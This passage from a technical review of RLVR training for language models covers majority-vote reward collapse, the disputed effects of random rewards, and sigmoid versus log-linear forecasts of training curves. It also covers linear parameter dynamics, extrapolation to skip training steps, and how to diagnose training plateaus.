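This may explain much of what happened in a majority-vote run that Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) used as a baseline in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. Reward accuracy fell sharply to about 0.4 in the middle and late stages, which they attribute to uncertain guesses turning into confident mistakes. It fell further in He and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was close to zero by step 200, so nearly all the majority answers must have been wrong by then.

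Li and colleagues' method accepts the most common answer when it makes up at least 40% of the answers. Below that, the model checks the leading answers by substituting them back into the problem, and training skips the problem if none passes. When agreement reaches 60%, the model also practises checking and receives a bonus for correct answers of unusual length. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

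| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| Majority voting | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| GRPO with reference answers | 45.6% | 70.2% |

Majority voting hardly improved pass@1 and lowered pass@16 by 12 points, as we would expect if it mainly reinforced answers the model was already most likely to give. With the new method, reward accuracy stayed at about 0.8. Checking and the length bonus both contributed to the improvement. On AIME 2025, pass@1 was 8.5% with neither, 13.5% with checking alone and 18.2% with both.

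### When self-derived rewards are safe

He et al. found that majority voting was stable on small sets of problems. Over 600 updates, training did not collapse on sets of 32 or 128 problems, but it did on sets of 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition, without their answers, improved results on both those problems and AIME 2024.

They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. A simpler explanation may be that the training signal disappears. The model soon gives the same answer every time to each of the 32 problems, so every group is unanimous and the updates stop before they do much damage.

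Training on the small sets helped even when the majority votes were wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect, and training on them still improved its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. In another test, training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two other problems. But confidence training applied directly to those two problems had also corrected them, so they were unusually likely to improve. The model can't have learned the right answers from the rewards in either test. Training probably made it more consistent, which helped wherever its preferred answer was already right.

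The time to collapse may also help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting generally gained more. Measuring the time to collapse took less than a fifth of the tokens needed for the full training runs and required no reference answers. This sample is too small to show how well the method would work for other models.

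A small amount of outside checking can prevent the collapse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems was enough when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though a reward decided by a coin flip has a J of zero and training on it should only add noise. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report that even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

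Shao and colleagues propose that clipping makes random rewards push the model in a consistent direction. The upper limit mainly restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, but negative advantages can still lower it, so on average clipping favours tokens that were already likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this would strengthen a habit of code-like reasoning, which they think helps the model solve mathematics problems. Whether such a habit helps depends on the model and the task, since imitation code ruined the arithmetic in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

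*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. These gains weaken the idea that the effect depends on a behavior specific to Qwen, but not the broader idea that random rewards bring out abilities the model already has.

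*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model can't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't address the main concern, which is whether the model had memorized the test problems.

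*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could start getting a question right because it learned to finish its answer or present it properly, so this definition partly assumes what the study sets out to explain.

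More than one of these explanations could be true. Memorized problems would explain why the gains are so large on MATH-500 and so small on newer tests, but not how random rewards lead the model to produce the memorized answers. Clipping or a fall in entropy could explain that. The change to the model wouldn't have to be very specific, since Wang and colleagues got a large gain on a smaller model of the same family from an entropy bonus alone.

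Random rewards also do not help every Qwen model. When Rad and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B's Python programs by a fair coin flip (J = 0), accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend running a random-reward control and testing on several model families and on benchmarks published after the model was trained.

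## Why gains level off as training continues

Long runs improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly, even when the verifier is sound. Sometimes the model has already learned most of what it can from its training problems, and more compute is wasted. In other runs, the model could still learn from the problems, but noise or a fault in the training system prevents it from doing so. A graph of average reward shows the same flat line in both cases.

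### Forecasting a run from its early part

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) testing how well the early part of a run predicts the rest. Their main model had 8 billion parameters and trained on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they held back 1,000. Every 100 steps, they measured the average pass rate on the held-back problems, using 16 answers to each. After about 1,500 GPU-hours, or one pass through the training problems, the results followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

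R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate before training. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The fitted curve for the final recipe, ScaleRL, has a ceiling of 61% and an exponent B of 1.92. On this curve, the model makes 50% of its possible gain by 2,542 GPU-hours (C_mid), 79% by twice that, 93% by four times that and 98% by eight times that. Late in the run, each doubling of compute cuts the remaining gap to the ceiling to about a quarter of its previous size.

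Some slowing would happen even if training worked perfectly. In the one-parameter model used earlier for hard problems, GRPO with very large groups raises θ at a rate of √(p(1 − p)). Near the end, the failure rate 1 − p falls as 4/t², where t is training time, so each doubling of t also cuts the failure rate to a quarter. The exponent of 2 may be close to 1.92 only by coincidence, since the measured curve averages over many different problems. In the simple model, the pass rate ends at 100%, so the model explains why progress slows but not why it would stop at 61%.

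The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and a larger batch. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half of the run closely followed the forecast. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse when fitted up to the same point. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 lowered its predicted ceiling from 100% to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

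Doubling the compute was a fairly easy test of the forecast because little improvement remained. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so a forecast of no further improvement would have been wrong by at most about 3 percentage points. The stability of the fitted ceiling is better evidence for the sigmoid than the accuracy of the forecast.

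### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one element at a time in a basic recipe similar to GRPO, with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Computing the model's output layer in 32-bit numbers gave the clearest gain, raising the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. This change reduces the numerical mismatch between generation and training.

The ceiling also depended on the loss function, and was much higher with CISPO or GSPO, the whole-answer method, than with DAPO's loss. CISPO caps each token's importance ratio but, unlike DAPO's clipping, keeps the token in the update. Changing DAPO's upper clipping limit also moved the ceiling, while CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

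Dropping unanimous groups from the batch also raised the ceiling. Unlike dynamic sampling, this method doesn't draw replacements. Unanimous groups contribute nothing to the gradient, so removing them can only change the scale of the update, which is now averaged over fewer prompts and no longer shrinks as unanimous groups become more common. AdamW largely cancels changes in scale, so it isn't obvious why the ceiling should rise.

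Another rule permanently retired any prompt that the model solved at least 90% of the time, and this also raised the ceiling. The rule discards some signal, since a prompt with a pass rate of exactly 90% still produces a mixed group of 16 about 81% of the time. It can also retire a prompt by mistake. If the pass rate is estimated from a single group of 16, a prompt with a true pass rate of 80% has a 14% chance of being retired. The compute saved on easy prompts evidently outweighed these losses.

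Delay mainly affected speed. Sending new parameters to the generating processors after every update, even in the middle of an answer, was much more efficient than alternating between generation and training. Allowing the training side to run four or eight updates ahead worked equally well. (The main text describes the ceilings of the two set-ups as similar, while an appendix lists this choice among the few that move the ceiling.)

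Most of these differences shrank in a second set of experiments. In each run, Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, changed one element back to its basic version, and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within about 2 points of each other, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs. The remaining differences were mostly in speed. With a common ceiling for all the runs, for instance, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 with DAPO's loss.

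The 9-point gain from higher precision therefore almost disappeared. One likely reason is that the effects of the recipe's elements overlap. Precise probabilities matter most when the loss is sensitive to errors in the ratio, and CISPO tolerates such errors. Higher precision still helped a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, with the rest of the recipe in place.

The early runs may also have been too short to measure a ceiling. If the basic recipe had followed ScaleRL's curve, the fits would have covered only the part between about a quarter and two-thirds of the total gain, with only about 15 measurements. In that range, a steep curve with a low ceiling looks much like a shallow curve with a high one. The basic recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were running over the length limit, so its low estimated ceiling may partly reflect the start of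 that instability.

Other changes to ScaleRL did move the ceiling in long runs:

| Run | Ceiling | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, 768 rollouts per batch | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 512 rollouts per batch | 60.5% | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| 2,048 rollouts per batch | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 8 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 58.5% | 2,542 | 2.44 |
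| 32 rollouts per prompt | 59.5% | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

The larger batch and the longer answers would both have looked like mistakes in a short experiment. By 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 93% of its possible gain, while the run with 2,048 rollouts had made only 46% of its own. Policy entropy did not reflect this difference, since it fell almost identically per step with 768 and 2,048 rollouts. Another drawback of smaller batches was that scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems was still rising.

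### Sigmoid or straight line

Several studies from 2026 use a simpler formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R_ref + b log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in compute. A short enough piece of a sigmoid looks like this line. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose the line because most of their runs ended long before levelling off, which left the ceiling undetermined. They trained small models on human chess games and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. Only the runs with their 20-million-parameter model had enough data to fit a sigmoid.

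A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising in a straight line forever. A measure without an upper limit need not level off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used an Elo rating, which measures relative skill, and found that it kept rising with the logarithm of compute. The relationship held well enough to predict results at up to 100 times as much compute.

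Cheng and colleagues fitted both the line and the sigmoid to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen3-14B-Base runs, one with the added programming problems and one without. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off and the line overestimated its scores by a growing margin. Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were generally good, but those for programming and planning were much less reliable.

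They also prove that both formulas approximate the training of a simplified model with a single training problem. As the range of pass rates being fitted narrows, each formula's largest possible error shrinks with the square of that range. Both formulas will therefore fit well over a narrow range, so a good fit there is no reason to believe one forecast over the other.

The fitted ceilings show that an estimate from a short run can be uninformative. The table gives results in percent, with compute measured in either GPU-hours or training steps.

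| Training data | Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling from GPU-hours | Ceiling from steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 87.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics and programming | MATH-500 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics and programming | AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics and programming | LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 |

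The first model's fitted ceiling of 100% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is the highest value the fit allowed, so the model should not be expected to solve every problem. For the second model, measuring training in steps instead of GPU-hours moved the LiveCodeBench ceiling by more than 10 points, although the run and its scores were the same. On AIME 2024, one fitted ceiling is below a score the model had already reached.

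Even a well-measured ceiling is specific to the recipe, training problems, starting model and test used, so a plateau is weak evidence about what a model could learn under other conditions. Khatri and colleagues state that their formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and the same 8-billion-parameter model had ceilings of 61% and 64.5% with different batch sizes. Cheng and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling on AIME 2024 from 36% to 47% by adding programming problems. Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining led to higher scores for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and to faster improvement as that amount increased. They saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

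### Nearly straight paths

While the pass rate levels off, the parameters may keep moving in much the same direction. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved copies of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters throughout training and fitted a straight line to each parameter's value over time. They did the same for the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of answers. The median R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for parameters across 12 RLVR runs, and from 0.73 to 0.84 for tokens.

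One explanation for why gains level off is noise in the training signal. Because every token in an answer gets the same credit, most of the change in any one token's probability is accidental. Over many steps these accidental changes cancel out, leaving a slow drift towards patterns that appear in many successful answers. Rare patterns appear too seldom to stand out from the noise. On this account, training keeps reinforcing patterns that emerged early and adds few new ones.

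Wang and colleagues tested and rejected several other explanations. The paths remained about as straight with a learning rate ten times higher, with a simpler optimizer in place of AdamW, and with no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

They also prove a theorem. Let v be the average of ∇log π over the starting model's successful answers. As long as the model stays close to its starting point, the GRPO gradient is approximately

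√(p / (1 − p)) v

where p is the current average pass rate. The direction v never changes, so the path is straight. The error in the approximation grows with the distance the model has moved.

The theorem doesn't support the noise account, because it uses the exact average gradient, which has no noise. Its path is straight because the model hardly moves, which is close to one of the explanations that Wang and colleagues reject. The approximation also fails once the model improves a lot. In the one-parameter model, GRPO's gradient is 0.4 at pass rates of both 20% and 80%. The theorem's formula gives 0.4 at the starting pass rate of 20% but 1.6 at 80%, because it doesn't account for how ∇log π for a correct answer shrinks as correct answers become common.

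One experiment added noise to supervised fine-tuning, which normally has much less of it than RLVR. Randomly reversing the training signal on some tokens raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. Increasing the noise raised R² only up to a point, after which it fell. This is some evidence that noise can straighten the path, but 0.58 is well below the RLVR results. The comparison between RLVR and ordinary fine-tuning is also weak because the fine-tuning run used a different model, a different dataset and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the RLVR runs.

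R² can mislead. Nelson and Kang (1983) showed in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that a straight line fitted over time to a random walk with no trend typically has an R² of about 0.44, regardless of the walk's length. The fine-tuning run's 0.43 is therefore about what a random walk with no trend would produce. The RLVR medians are clearly higher, so the drift is probably real, but they don't establish that it is linear. A straight line also fits square-root growth with an R² of 0.96, even though such growth covers half its distance in the first quarter of the run.

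### Skipping steps by extrapolation

Prediction is a better test, because the past steps of a trendless random walk don't help predict the next ones. Wang and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model at steps 0 and 300 and extended the line between them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved until the equivalent of step 900, then declined. The direction from the first 300 steps was evidently still useful well beyond them, even if real training would not have followed exactly that path.

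The practical method alternates between real training and extrapolation. In most of the main comparisons, it took 100 real steps and then extrapolated by the equivalent of another 100. The table gives accuracy in percent for the same number of real steps. The average covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench.

| Real steps | AIME 2024, standard | AIME 2024, with jumps | Average, standard | Average, with jumps |
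|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.7 | 33.2 | 42.1 | 43.8 |
| 400 | 33.9 | 36.7 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
| 800 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| 1,200 | 38.3 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 46.8 |

The jumps helped on the mathematics tests at every budget, while results on LiveCodeBench were mixed. The 6.1-fold speedup that Wang and colleagues report comes from a more aggressive schedule, with jumps of 100 steps after every 20 real ones. With this schedule, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for standard training. Counting the skipped steps, that is 1,080 steps, so a skipped step improved accuracy about as much as a real one. The speedup depends heavily on the target, and the best reported for reaching 40% was 1.6-fold. When the accuracy curve is nearly flat, a difference of a point or two can change the number of steps needed to reach a target by hundreds.

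It is unclear why such short stretches of training point in a useful direction. Wang and colleagues report that individual gradients have a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of movement. If each update had a correlation of 0.03 and the rest were independent noise, 20 updates of size 1 would move the model 0.6 in the main direction and about 4.5 in random ones. Extending the line through those updates by 100 steps would mostly amplify noise. AdamW averages recent gradients, so the actual updates may be more consistent than this. Taking bigger steps did not work, since a learning rate ten times higher lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 32%.

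A second method extrapolates the model's token scores, rather than its parameters, from two saved versions. It raised the average over the same four benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.7%, but it requires running both versions for every answer. The method outperformed models that continued real training, including after their performance had begun to collapse, so some of the later updates must have made the model worse.

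Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly amplifies abilities the model already had. But a model can move steadily in one direction during training and still begin to behave in a new way, so a straight path doesn't prove their conclusion. Shen and colleagues measured the probability of every legal chess move before and after training. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

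### Exhausted signal and lost signal

A run has exhausted its signal when the model reliably solves the problems it can learn from, so further updates have nothing to correct. Adding new problems helps in this case. If the model still fails on problems it could learn from but updates no longer improve it, the run has lost its signal. New problems may then change nothing, because the plateau was not caused by a lack of them.

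Average reward doesn't show how many groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. With 16 answers per problem and a pass rate of 61%, almost every group is mixed if the model solves each problem 61% of the time, whereas no group is mixed if it always solves 61% of the problems and never solves the rest.

More detailed measurements are usually easy to collect:

| Measurement | Exhausted | Lost |
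|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups | Mostly all right | Increasingly all wrong, on problems the model used to solve sometimes |
| Pass rate on held-back problems | Steady | Falling, or level while many training groups are still mixed |
| Answers that run over the length limit | Few | Rising |
| Gap between generation and training probabilities | Steady | Growing |
| Continuing with new problems of medium difficulty | Improvement resumes | Little change |

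Khatri and colleagues found the share of answers that exceed the length limit particularly informative as a warning of instability. With 768 rollouts per batch, training usually became unstable when that share reached 10% to 15%, and performance didn't recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL runs on the same model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. Another warning might be that the parameters' paths stop being straight. Wang and colleagues saw this happen near entropy collapse, but they don't know which comes first.

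Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, starts from similar symptoms. If the reward rises while test scores fall, Verma recommends checking the reward first. If the share of solved problems stays flat although some answers earn reward, Verma recommends first checking whether the model can do the task. The second check matters because a problem the model has never solved has not been exhausted and had no training signal to lose.

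A model can seem to have nothing left to learn from its training problems when it still fails some of them occasionally, as with the saturated problems. Sampling more answers reveals these rare failures. To test whether noise is preventing improvement, a developer can continue training from a saved version of the model on the same problems, but with a larger batch or more precise probabilities. If improvement resumes, the model could still learn from those problems. This seems to have been true of ScaleRL's standard run, because the same model and training set had a ceiling 3.5 points higher with a larger batch.
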